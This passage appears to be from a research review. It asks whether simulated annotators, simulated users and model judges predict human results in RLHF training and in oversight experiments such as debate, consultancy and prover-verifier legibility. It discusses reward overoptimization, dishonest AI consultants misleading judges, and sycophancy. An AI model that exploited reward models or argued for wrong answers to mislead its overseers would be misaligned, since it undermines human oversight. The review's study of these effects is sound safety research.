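Most of these systems provide little evidence about whether simulated training predicts human training. The four outside models were the same in both columns, so only the annotators changed. These four models include the best and worst systems on the list, and almost any competent annotator would rank GPT-4 above LLaMA without fine-tuning. The two SFT models were not trained on feedback.

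The remaining four methods ranked in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance one time in 24. This is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than a correlation of 0.98 over ten systems suggests.

The method effects are more informative. The table gives each method's gain over the starting point, in percentage points.

| Method | Gain in simulation | Gain with people |
|---|---|---|
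| PPO | +10.1 | +10.8 |
| Best-of-1024 | +8.3 | +6.4 |
| Expert iteration | +5.2 | +1.4 |
| Binary FeedME | −0.1 | −6.4 |

PPO was best with both simulated and human feedback, so choosing the method that won in simulation would have had zero regret. PPO's gain was also almost identical in the two settings. Simulation predicted the results of lower-ranked methods less well. Expert iteration appeared to help in simulation but made little difference with human feedback, and Binary FeedME appeared harmless in simulation but made the chatbot clearly worse with human feedback. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points if their errors are independent. PPO led best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points in simulation, so their order could easily have been reversed.

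Whether a method's win rate is above or below 50% also depends on the baseline. PPO's win rate against Davinci003 was 55.1% with human feedback but 46.8% in simulation. The simulator ranked all four methods correctly, but a team using it to find out whether its chatbot had overtaken Davinci003 would have got the wrong answer.

Three more methods have only simulated results. DPO tied with PPO at 46.8% in simulation, but nobody knows whether people would have favored it. The researchers left the other two, Quark and binary reward conditioning, out of the human evaluation because they had done badly during development. Kocmi and colleagues suspected the same selection problem in machine translation.

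The simulator was also less useful for choosing settings than for choosing methods. Researchers using PPO must set the strength of its penalty for moving away from the starting model. Dubois and colleagues settled on 0.02 with human feedback, ten times the 0.002 they used with simulated feedback. They tuned each separately, so their results do not show how well PPO would have done with human feedback at the simulated setting.

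Simulated and human annotators may also agree on the order of the methods simply because both tend to prefer longer answers. People preferred the longer of two answers 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. The starting chatbot's answers averaged 278 characters, and choosing the best of 16 by reward raised that to 570. PPO also lengthened answers. Ranking by length alone might therefore have put these methods above the starting chatbot, so the agreement doesn't establish that the simulated annotators recognized quality as people do.

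### Consistent annotators hide overoptimization

Dubois and colleagues also tried a much simpler simulator, a single GPT-4 prompt with no added noise. It agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers about 65% of the time, nearly as often as another crowdworker did (66%). The 13 annotators together also reached 65%, but reversing a quarter of their choices should reduce that to about 58% (0.75 × 65 + 0.25 × 35). Judged by agreement on individual items, the single GPT-4 prompt was therefore the better proxy for training.

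GPT-4 alone was much worse than the noisy pool of 13 simulated annotators at predicting the effects of training. With human feedback, the chatbots improved as their reward rose and then got worse as it rose further, which is called overoptimization. The pool reproduced this pattern. With GPT-4 alone, win rates kept climbing, and best-of-1024 finished well above PPO, although people had rated PPO 4.4 points above best-of-1024.

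Overoptimization happens because a reward model predicts imperfectly what annotators want, and searching through more answers is more likely to turn up its mistakes. Suppose that one answer in 200 is poor but has a quirk that earns it the highest reward. The chance of getting at least one such answer is about 8% in a batch of 16 and more than 99% in a batch of 1,024. In the human experiment, best-of-16 won 51% of comparisons and best-of-1024 won 50.7%, so generating 64 times as many answers did not raise the win rate.

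The researchers suspected that inconsistent annotators make this worse, because a reward model trained on their choices has more mistakes to exploit. They measured inconsistency as how often a single choice differs from the majority of three others from the same source.

| Source of the choices | Disagreement with the majority | Overoptimization |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes |
| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of choices reversed | 0.43 | Yes |
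| 13 simulated annotators, no reversals | 0.26 | No |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.10 | No |

Random reversals mattered more to overoptimization than the variety of annotators did. In best-of-*n* tests, adding reversals to GPT-4 alone also seemed to produce overoptimization, though the effect was strongest with all 13 annotators. Using 13 annotators without reversals did not produce it.

The simulator reproduced overoptimization partly because it was tuned to do so. The researchers tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of its choices, and selected 25% because it was the lowest rate at which overoptimization appeared. Fitting a simulator to a known failure is easier than predicting an unknown one. The fitted simulator was also less consistent than the crowdworkers (0.43 against 0.35, where higher means less consistent). If the simulator needs more random noise than people show in order to reproduce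 overoptimization, human feedback probably causes it in other ways as well, perhaps because some human errors follow patterns that a reward model can learn.

Dubois and colleagues asked people to judge PPO models trained on different sources of feedback. The noisy pool simulated human feedback more faithfully, but training on its feedback produced worse chatbots.

| Source of PPO's feedback | Human win rate (%) |
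|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 55 |
| GPT-4 alone | 50 |
| No feedback (SFT 10k) | 44 |
| Noisy pool of 13 annotators | 43 |

GPT-4 alone was the better simulator for training a good chatbot without paying for human feedback, while the noisy pool was better for predicting which method would work best with human feedback. The same distinction between replacing people and predicting them arose in Tao and Li's results.

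The last row also shows that a simulated score can be misleading. The simulated annotators rated PPO about ten points above its starting point, but people saw no improvement in the best PPO model trained on the noisy pool. The simulated gain correctly predicted what PPO would achieve after retraining on human feedback, but not how people would rate the model trained in simulation.

### Simulated users in place of 530 participants

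In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower use of simulation with many more people. They examined whether users prefer chatbots tailored to them individually, and whether simulated users would give the same answer. Real and simulated users evaluated the same chatbots, so the study tests simulated users as judges of a finished model, not as a source of feedback for training.

In 2023, 1,500 people had talked to chatbots, rated the answers and described what they wanted from AI. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

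- **Base**, an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- **pooled finetuning**, the same model trained on everyone's 2023 preferences together;
- **personalized finetuning**, which also learned a short code for each user;
- **personalized prompting**, which gave an untrained Llama model a written description of the user.

Each participant held four sets of conversations, on a free topic, personal values, a controversial issue and emotional wellbeing. In each set, they wrote an opening message, chose the best of the replies from four models, talked to all four for at least two minutes, and then ranked and rated the models.

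| Model | Chosen for best opening reply (%) | Rating compared with Base (0–100 scale) | Average length of opening reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized finetuning | 31.8 | +5.8 | 355 |
| Pooled finetuning | 28.5 | +4.3 | 355 |
| Base | 22.0 | 0 | 306 |
| Personalized prompting | 17.7 | −3.6 | 262 |

The gaps between models were clear except between the two finetuned models. Ratings were about 1.5 points higher for the personalized one, but when participants ranked the models after talking to them, the difference in first-place rankings was not statistically significant.

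The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details and written preferences. In one simulation, it read the person's conversations and ranked the four models. In another, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The third simulation was the same as the second, except that it began with the person's actual opening message.

To compare overall results, Kirk and colleagues gave each model a "worth" that best explained the rankings. Under this method,

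probability that a model is ranked first = its worth / sum of all four worths,

and the same rule applies to the remaining models for second and third place. They also calculated Kendall's tau within each trial, to see how well GPT-4o predicted one person's ranking of one set of conversations.

| Rankings compared with people's | Correlation of worths | Error in the overall order | Average tau per trial | Favorite model predicted (%) |
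|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reading human conversations | 0.99 | Swaps the top two | 0.22 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o holding its own conversations | 0.98 | None | 0.11 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o starting from the human's message | 0.95 | Swaps the bottom two | about 0.1 | about 32 |
| The same people's own ratings | – | – | 0.57 | 68.8 |

The last row checks consistency by comparing each person's ranking with the order implied by the ratings they gave in the same trial. Because people gave both in one sitting, 0.57 probably overstates how closely they would repeat a ranking on another day. GPT-4o still fell far short. Its tau of 0.11 means it ordered about 56% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

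The individual predictions were poor, but the overall ranking was still good, because many of the errors could cancel out over the 1,855 trials that Kirk and colleagues compared. The best judges in Han and Kim's study also produced a good overall ranking despite poor individual predictions.

The correlations overstate how well the simulations match human ratings, because each covers only four models. A correlation close to 1 mostly requires the simulator to separate the two finetuned models from the other two. The simulation with the highest correlation, 0.99, ranked the wrong model first. That mistake would do little harm, since people barely distinguished the top two. It is more worrying that the third simulation swapped the bottom two. People clearly rated personalized prompting below Base, so a researcher using that simulation could have concluded that a harmful method helps.

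A perfect order would again occur by chance one time in 24, and an order with at most one neighboring pair reversed would occur one time in six. A crude ranking of the models by the length of their opening replies would also have done well. It puts the two finetuned models level at the top, then Base, then prompting. People favored longer replies, and GPT-4o favored them about as strongly. Personalized finetuning kept some of its advantage after the researchers controlled for length, so length does not fully explain what people liked, but it may explain much of why the simulations matched their preferences.

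GPT-4o was also strongly influenced by the order in which it saw the models. The order was randomized, so each of the four positions should have received 25% of first places. People gave each position between 23% and 29%. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it gave the first position 44.9% and the last 7.2%. Because of the randomization, this bias added noise but didn't favor any one model. In an experiment that always listed the new method first, the bias could have decided the result.

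### Conversations that people would not have had

A simulator that only reads finished answers can only misjudge them, but a simulated user who talks to the model can also change what the model does.

GPT-4o tended to raise general policy topics such as universal basic income and remote work. People talked more about divisive subjects such as abortion, and about events too recent to be in GPT-4o's training data. Simulated users also resembled one another far more than real users did, especially in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

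Kirk and colleagues used another model to score the users' writing on scales from 1 to 10. For naturalness, people averaged 7.3 and the simulated users 2.3. For sycophancy, meaning excessive praise and agreement, people averaged 1.2 and the simulated users 3.4. The chatbots' replies were also more sycophantic, more specific and considerably more opinionated with simulated users than with people.

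Some effects changed direction in simulation. In human conversations, a more sycophantic message from the user predicted a more sycophantic reply at the next turn, but in simulated conversations it predicted a less sycophantic one. A method for preventing escalating flattery could therefore appear to work with simulated users only because the flattery never began to escalate. The correct ranking of four models does not rule out this error.

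The researchers point out that GPT-4o with a written profile is a common but basic simulator, and that more advanced ones might perform better. Studies of AI agents have found related problems. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on a benchmark in which an agent helps a user complete a task, and found that the simulators made agents look more successful than they were. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used retail tasks from the same benchmark with participants in four countries. Agents scored higher with simulated users than with real ones on moderately difficult tasks but lower on hard tasks, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error. Changing the model that simulated the user changed agents' success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

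### Recent work that relies on simulated feedback

Researchers still develop training methods on simulated feedback, and only some of them check the results with people.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares four versions of RLHF, but not under both simulated and real human feedback. The best version updates the chatbot continuously and asks for feedback on the pairs of answers where its reward model is most uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 choices between answers, it matched what the standard version achieved with 200,000. The team projects that one million choices would match what the standard version achieves with one billion.

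A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback made all those choices and calculated the win rates. The team reasoned that because this simulator was much larger than the 9-billion-parameter chatbots, its behavior would be complex enough for the results to be "more likely to carry over to real human choices". This argument concerns premise 2, that people share the features that made the method work, but the paper does not test that premise with human raters.

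That test is worth running because the simulator may not predict how well the new method works with people. The simulator chooses between two answers at random, with probabilities based on their rewards. But it uses the same set of rewards for every choice, whereas people can disagree about what makes an answer good. If people disagree most on the pairs that the method selects, the method will learn less from each choice than it does in simulation. The method also includes a fix for a collapse in performance that affected earlier versions after prolonged training. The *AlpacaFarm* results show that this kind of decline can appear or disappear when the annotators change, so the fix might not work as well with people.

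Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, checked their simulators against people but not the methods trained with them. They trained models to write a user's next message and privately rate the assistant's last reply. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for models that were only instructed to act like users.

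They then trained assistants with five combinations of simulator and reward, and had a Gemini model mark the results against checklists. The assistants satisfied between 39.8% and 41.4% of the checklist items, up from 28.8% before training. Training clearly helped by this measure, but the five scores are too close to rank the assistants reliably, and no human raters compared them.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. One simulator was a model instructed to play a user. Another was the same underlying model finetuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Then 283 people used pairs of assistants for writing tasks and chose the better reply at each turn.

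| Comparison | Result with people |
|---|---|
| Trained with the role-playing simulator vs. untrained | 50.6% preferred the trained assistant |
| Trained with the finetuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% preferred the trained assistant |
| Finetuned simulator vs. role-playing simulator | 57.3% preferred the finetuned simulator's assistant |

Model judges scored conversations between the role-playing simulator and the assistant it had trained at 88.5 out of 100, compared with 68.5 for the untrained assistant, but people could not tell the two assistants apart. Similarly, in *AlpacaFarm*, PPO's ten-point gain disappeared when people judged the model trained in simulation.

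Testing the role-play-trained assistant with an unfamiliar simulator would have given only a partial warning that its gains might not carry over to people. When the finetuned simulator played the user, this assistant's advantage over the untrained one fell from 20 points to 12. People's preferences suggest almost no advantage, at least on writing tasks. The assistant trained with the finetuned simulator came first both with that simulator and with people, so the simulator was better at identifying the best assistant than at estimating the gains.

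Suh and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in assistants when they replaced the role-playing model with more capable ones, but assistants did improve when the finetuned simulator was larger. Although they used only model judges, this is a reason to doubt Asghari and colleagues' hope that a larger simulator's results will carry over to real people, since greater capability may make a simulator more fluent without making it more like a person.

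Training with a simulated user can also work well for real users. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained an assistant to ask useful questions before writing a description for an image generator. They hid details of the intended image from the assistant and rewarded it for recovering them from a simulated user who knew them. In a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions, the trained assistant helped users match a reference image more closely than the original assistant did, with fewer questions and in less time.

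This result confirms the direction of one method's effect but doesn't test a ranking of methods. The simulation probably transferred well because it required little of the simulated user, which only had to supply certain facts when asked. People looking at a picture can also do this, and the simulated user's preferences hardly mattered.

### Taste and knowledge

The main objection to using these studies as evidence about oversight is that their simulators were mostly capable models imitating people's tastes, whereas a small model in an oversight experiment represents a person who does not know enough to judge the answer.

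In *AlpacaFarm*, GPT-4 supervised a far less capable 7-billion-parameter chatbot, the reverse of the usual relationship. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes an "oracle" much more powerful than the models being trained, and that developers of the most advanced models will not have one. The instructions were also fairly simple, so the crowdworkers could usually judge the answers for themselves. Both *AlpacaFarm* and *PRISM-X* used human preference as the standard of success, so an answer that most people liked counted as good even if it was wrong.

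This difference is likely to matter. In the experiments by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, GPT-4o was a good proxy for people on chatbot comparisons but a poor one on the blog posts, which people were bad at judging. Oversight researchers need predictions for tasks that people are bad at judging.

The finding about consistency may still apply to small supervisors. A finetuned small model normally gives the same label whenever it sees the same example, as the single GPT-4 annotator did. Researchers who train a reward model on such labels and then optimize against it could miss overoptimization that would appear with human labels, even if the small model usually agrees with people on individual items.

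Adding random errors is an incomplete remedy because it imitates only careless mistakes, which other annotators will usually correct. People who lack the knowledge to judge an answer may all accept the same convincing but false one, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to reward it. In Wei and colleagues' image experiments on CIFAR-10, the training methods ranked very differently with random errors than with human errors at the same rate.

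## Debate and consultancy with human judges and with model judges

Judges in debate and consultancy experiments, unlike the raters in the preference studies, lack information and have to get it from models that may be defending a wrong answer. In one of the few matched experiments on judges, Khan and colleagues tested both procedures with human and model judges on the same questions.

### People and models on the same story questions

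The questions come from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues chose questions about old science-fiction stories that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time, but that fewer than half did after 45 seconds with the story. The judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction.

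GPT-4-Turbo argued in both debate and consultancy, and judges were instructed to trust only quotations that the software had verified. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Consultants could write twice as much per turn as each debater, so judges had about the same amount to read either way.

In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

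| Help given to the judge | Accuracy of people (%) | Accuracy of models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 |
| Consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |

The human figures for consultancy and debate combine sessions where people only read a finished transcript with sessions where they also asked questions. Khan and colleagues tried four judge models, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate.

The three conditions rank in the same order with human judges as with model judges, which would happen by chance one time in six. The sizes of the method effects, in percentage points, agree much less closely.

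| Comparison | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy over no help | +18 | +6 |
| Debate over no help | +28 | +28 |
| Debate over consultancy | +10 | +22 |

A researcher with only the model results would have correctly chosen debate over consultancy, but would have expected an advantage more than twice as large as the one found with human judges. They would also have concluded that consultancy is nearly useless, although it helped human judges a lot.

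The identical 28-point gain from debate for human and model judges may be a coincidence. Khan and colleagues measured people's unaided accuracy in a separate experiment with 24 other questions. If accuracy varied between questions with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average over 24 questions would have a standard error of about 5 points. Someone who knows nothing about a story should score close to 50%, and if that were the baseline for both kinds of judge, debate would add 38 points for people and 26 for models. The difference between debate and consultancy doesn't depend on this baseline, so it is the most reliable comparison in the study.

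The same gain in accuracy also closes a different share of the gap when judges start from different levels. Khan and colleagues calculated PGR for model judges, measuring the gap between an unaided judge and a judge who has the story. Models with the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed 28 of 44.5 points, a PGR of 0.63, while consultancy had a PGR of 0.13. People with the story scored 89% in earlier tests, which Khan and colleagues regard as a lower bound for these questions, so PGR for people is at most 0.97 with debate and 0.62 with consultancy. If people with the story were always right, the figures would be 0.70 and 0.45.

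Forty-seven questions are too few to estimate the size of these gaps precisely, but their direction is more certain. Debate also beat consultancy for every model judge on a larger set of 400 questions, and for human judges in every pilot experiment that compared the two.

### Why consultancy helped people more

In consultancy, the consultant defends the right answer half the time, so

judge's accuracy = 50% + ½ × (share of honest consultants believed − share of dishonest consultants believed).

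With an accuracy of 54%, the model judges could barely tell when a consultant was misleading them. They believed honest consultants only 8 percentage points more often than dishonest ones. For human judges, whose accuracy was 78%, the difference was 56 points.

The way Khan and colleagues prepared the arguments may have contributed to this. GPT-4-Turbo selected the drafts, so the arguments were tuned to what persuaded that model. In tests with a GPT-4-Turbo judge, selecting for persuasiveness made the judge less accurate in consultancy, because dishonest consultants gained more from it than honest ones. It made the judge more accurate in debate, though the benefit shrank when a different model selected the drafts. Selection by GPT-4-Turbo should therefore widen the gap between debate and consultancy more for a GPT-4-Turbo judge than for people, who are persuaded by somewhat different things.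 An experiment that selected drafts by human preference might find a larger gap with people too.

There is better evidence that debate itself works similarly for human and model judges. Model judges became less accurate when debaters could only argue and not quote, and more accurate when debaters could only quote. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. This supports premise 2, that people share the features that made the method help, but only for questions that a few verified passages can settle. Without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out.

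### Asking questions, pooling votes and changing the debaters

Khan and colleagues also tested several changes to the procedures on both kinds of judge.

| Change | Effect with people | Effect with models |
|---|---|---|
| Judge asks questions during a debate | None | Lower accuracy |
| Several verdicts per question, debate | 88% rises to 95–98% | About 4 points higher |
| Several verdicts per question, consultancy | Higher accuracy | Up to 0.5 points lower |

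The result for questions surprised the researchers, since a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate toward whatever is still unclear. A researcher relying on model judges would have correctly left the questions out, but would have thought interaction was harmful rather than useless. The setups differed slightly, as people asked their own questions, whereas GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions for all the model judges, including the weaker ones.

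The human and model results differ more clearly on whether pooling verdicts helps. A team that piloted pooling on models would have decided against using it in consultancy, where it helped human judges. This is probably because several people make different mistakes, while several runs of one model repeat the same ones. The 4-point gain from pooling model verdicts cut errors by 19%, which implies that a single run was right about 79% of the time and three pooled runs about 83%. Three independent judges who were each right 79% of the time would reach 89% by majority vote.

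The human votes had another advantage because they pooled verdicts on the same question from people who had heard a consultant defend the right answer and people who had heard one defend the wrong answer. This mixture could cancel errors, much as a debate does. The model votes probably lacked it, so the comparison overstates how much of the difference comes from the judges themselves.

People and models also differ in how well their confidence tracks their accuracy. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts in which the human judge's stated confidence was below 75%, the remaining 65% were 94% accurate. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts, especially in consultancy, where even its most confident verdicts were not very accurate. A rule that sends uncertain cases to someone else would therefore look less useful when tested with the model than it is with people.

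In the last comparison, Khan and colleagues varied the debaters, which they rated on the chess Elo scale by how often model judges sided with them. GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141, Claude 2.1 was rated 79 and GPT-3.5 was rated −60, which implies that model judges would side with Claude over GPT-3.5 in about 69% of debates. As expected from the ratings, people were less accurate when either of the two weaker models debated. But their results with Claude and with GPT-3.5 were very similar, even though the rating gap between those two was much larger than the gap between Claude and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues concluded that people and models differ in what persuades them. This evidence is indirect because the two weaker models never debated each other in front of people, and it comes from only 32 questions.

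### When only the debaters change

A judge's results also depend on who is arguing. Michael and colleagues used only human judges and varied the experts, who were either GPT-4 or people, mostly from a university debate team. The questions again came from QuALITY.

| Who argued | Accuracy with debate (%) | Accuracy with consultancy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84 | 74 | +10 |
| GPT-4 | 78 | 80 | −2 |

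Debate had a statistically significant advantage over consultancy when human experts argued (p = 0.04). The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 argued, mainly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 60% of the time when a human consultant did. GPT-4 also repeated itself, and about a third of the material it quoted in debates had already appeared.

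The GPT-4 result contradicts Khan and colleagues less than it seems to. It comes from 87 debates and 76 consultancies. If those sessions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −14.5 to +10.5 points, which just includes the 10-point advantage they found. Khan and colleagues' first pilot also used GPT-4 without selecting among drafts, and human judges still did better with debate.

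Still, this comparison shows how easily a mismatch could mislead someone studying proxies. Suppose a researcher compared model judges in one study with human judges in another and found that debate helped only the models. If the human study had used weaker debaters, the debaters alone might explain the difference.

Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate. In 25% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Model judges in a fixed-length debate cannot make this mistake, and Khan and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds partly to prevent it. A busy overseer may well stop early, so a fixed-length proxy experiment could overestimate how well debate works.

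The choice of outcome measure matters too. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued.

A judge who immediately answers "50%" scores −1. The average score was −0.89 for debates between people, −1.16 for GPT-4 consultancy, −1.20 for GPT-4 debate and −1.24 for human consultancy, the same order as for accuracy. In the last three, judges did worse on average than if they had immediately answered "50%", because they spent extra rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong.

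In two earlier studies, human judges performed about as well without any arguments as with them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a text write one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, then showed both to people who had not read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by the same group, added a round of counter-arguments.

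Results with model judges would not have predicted this. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and further rounds did not help. People may need longer debates than models do, and 44% of the human judges they surveyed wanted more than three rounds. But the arguments, the instructions and the judges' training also differed between these studies, and any of these could explain why debate failed in 2022 and worked later. The number of rounds would be easy to vary with both kinds of judge.

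### Nine tasks with model judges only

Kenton and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and consultant. Debate beat consultancy throughout, which agrees with the human results on stories. Whether judges did better with debate than with no help depended on the task and the judge model.

| Judge model | Debate compared with no help, article hidden from judge | Debate compared with no help, nothing hidden |
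|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No benefit | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

The last column covers text questions in areas such as mathematics, science and logic. The sign of the effect on these questions depends on the judge model, with three different results across the four models, so they cannot all be good proxies for people. Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. This choice makes sense in theory, but only a test with human judges could confirm it.

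Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the model had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. Some people would presumably catch such a flaw once a debater pointed it out, in which case debate would help them more on these puzzles than it helped the model.

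Whether model judges are more accurate with debate or consultancy depends on whether the consultant is assigned an answer or chooses one. In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy, where the consultant chooses, judges were more accurate than in the equivalent form of debate on tasks where an article was hidden from them. The consultant was right on 88% of those questions, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 88%. Debate was still much better at exposing the consultant's mistakes. The human studies comparing debate with consultancy all assigned the answers, so they don't show whether the order would also reverse with human judges.

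Khan and colleagues' study is the closest human comparison for Kenton and colleagues' because both used QuALITY and similar instructions. But the debaters came from different companies, and the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study saw different questions from the model judges in the other. Selecting the most persuasive of several drafts raised accuracy for Khan and colleagues but made no clear difference for Kenton and colleagues. Because these two experiments with models gave different results, a human result that matched only one of them would be hard to interpret.

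### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19. Many people already have firm views on this subject, whereas people who judge fictional stories have no stake in the answer. The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics, who thought the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. Each judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after hearing from GPT-4o as a consultant or as a pair of debaters.

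| Judges | Debate: accuracy before → after (%) | Consultancy: accuracy before → after (%) | Final difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | +10.1 |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | +15.2 |
| Skeptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | +4.7 |

Debate made both mainstream judges and skeptics about 7 points more accurate, whereas a consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics somewhat more accurate. When a consultant contradicted a correct initial answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges' verdicts stayed correct, compared with 60.9% of skeptics'. The difference between the groups is uncertain, however, because a statistical test of whether debate changed the effect of prior beliefs was not significant (p = 0.13).

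The 10-point advantage for debate is probably somewhat too large. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and were more carefully selected. Comparing how much judges' scores changed, instead of their final scores, reduces the advantage to 8.3 points, but this doesn't correct for any greater ability to learn from the arguments. A later version of the study by Rahman and colleagues adds human judges on climate claims and reports an advantage of 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

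Rahman and colleagues also ran debate and consultancy with model judges. With debate, GPT-4o was right on 69.8% of the COVID-19 claims and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, on 70.7%, both within a point of the human figure. Every kind of judge was more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the margin for Qwen was 19.0 points, the largest of any judge and nearly twice the human margin.

Qwen's accuracy with consultancy was thus 51.7%. By the formula above, it accepted the answers of honest consultants only about 3 percentage points more often than those of dishonest ones. Human judges accepted the answers of 84% of the consultants who were right and 63% of those who were wrong, a difference of 21 points. As with the story questions, debate looked better relative to consultancy with the model judge because a single consultant misled it so easily.

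The researchers then gave GPT-4o personas, each describing a particular participant's age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19, and told it to judge as that person. With debate, these judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. Rahman and colleagues see this accuracy as a reason to use such judges for oversight. But the people being imitated scored only 70.1%, so the higher accuracy is a drawback for predicting what people will do.

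Agreement on individual claims tells the same story.

| Judge model | Agreement with people, consultancy (%) | Agreement with people, debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 52.2 | 67.9 |
| With a persona | 64.7 | 66.1 |

Rahman and colleagues compare these figures with 50%, but that is too low a standard for debate, because two judges who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of the claims even if their errors were unrelated. After Goel and colleagues' correction for chance, agreement in debates was about 0.24 without a persona and 0.12 with one. In debates, the personas made GPT-4o more accurate but did not make its judgments more like those of the people it was imitating. In consultancy, the personas did increase agreement with people, which was barely above 50% without them.

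In debates, adding a persona raised agreement with mainstream judges slightly, from 65.5% to 67.2%, but lowered agreement with skeptical judges from 70.4% to 64.8%. These rates give little reason to think the personas captured the difference between the two belief groups. A direct test would check whether mainstream personas lose accuracy after consultancy while skeptical personas gain it.

### Whether better models make better stand-ins

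Model judges seem to have caught up with human judges in accuracy, but the studies being compared used different tasks and different kinds of people. In the study by Khan and colleagues, model judges were 12 points less accurate than human judges with debate. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, they were as accurate as human judges, and about 8 points more accurate when given personas. Khan and colleagues had screened their human judges and given them five weeks of practice, whereas Rahman and colleagues recruited theirs for their beliefs.

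Comparing several judge models on the same questions avoids this problem. On the 400 story questions, more capable judges were more accurate with debate but barely more accurate with consultancy, so debate's advantage grew as the judges improved. People were more accurate than any of the models, so this trend would suggest a very large advantage for debate with human judges, but it was only 10 points. On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage was larger with the small Qwen model than with GPT-4o. The difference between debate and consultancy therefore did not consistently get closer to the human result as judge models became more capable.

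The QuALITY stories are in the public domain and have probably been in training data for years. Michael and colleagues warned that a model judge might have memorized a story that is supposed to be hidden from it. The models that Khan and colleagues used scored 48% without help, so they showed no sign of this. But all the judge models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and a researcher would have to check each newer model.

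As models get stronger, choosing or weakening a model judge until its accuracy matches people's may not be enough to make it a reliable proxy. In the COVID-19 results, people and Qwen were almost equally accurate after a debate, at 70.1% and 70.7%, but after a consultancy people were right 60.0% of the time and Qwen 51.7%. A researcher who had matched the two on debate would have underestimated people's accuracy after a consultancy by about 8 points.

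## Whether solutions made checkable for a small model are checkable for people

A small model can also take a person's place during training. Developers train a large model to write solutions that a small model can check. After training, they test whether people can check the solutions too. They predict that a change that helps the small model check solutions will also help people check them.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment at OpenAI and reported it in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to notice any mistake. Their tasks were school mathematics problems with known answers, and their models came from the GPT-4 family. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a small model, the verifier, scored each one by how likely it was to be right. Pretraining the verifier took about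 a thousandth as much computing power as pretraining the prover.

The training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using a balanced mixture of both.
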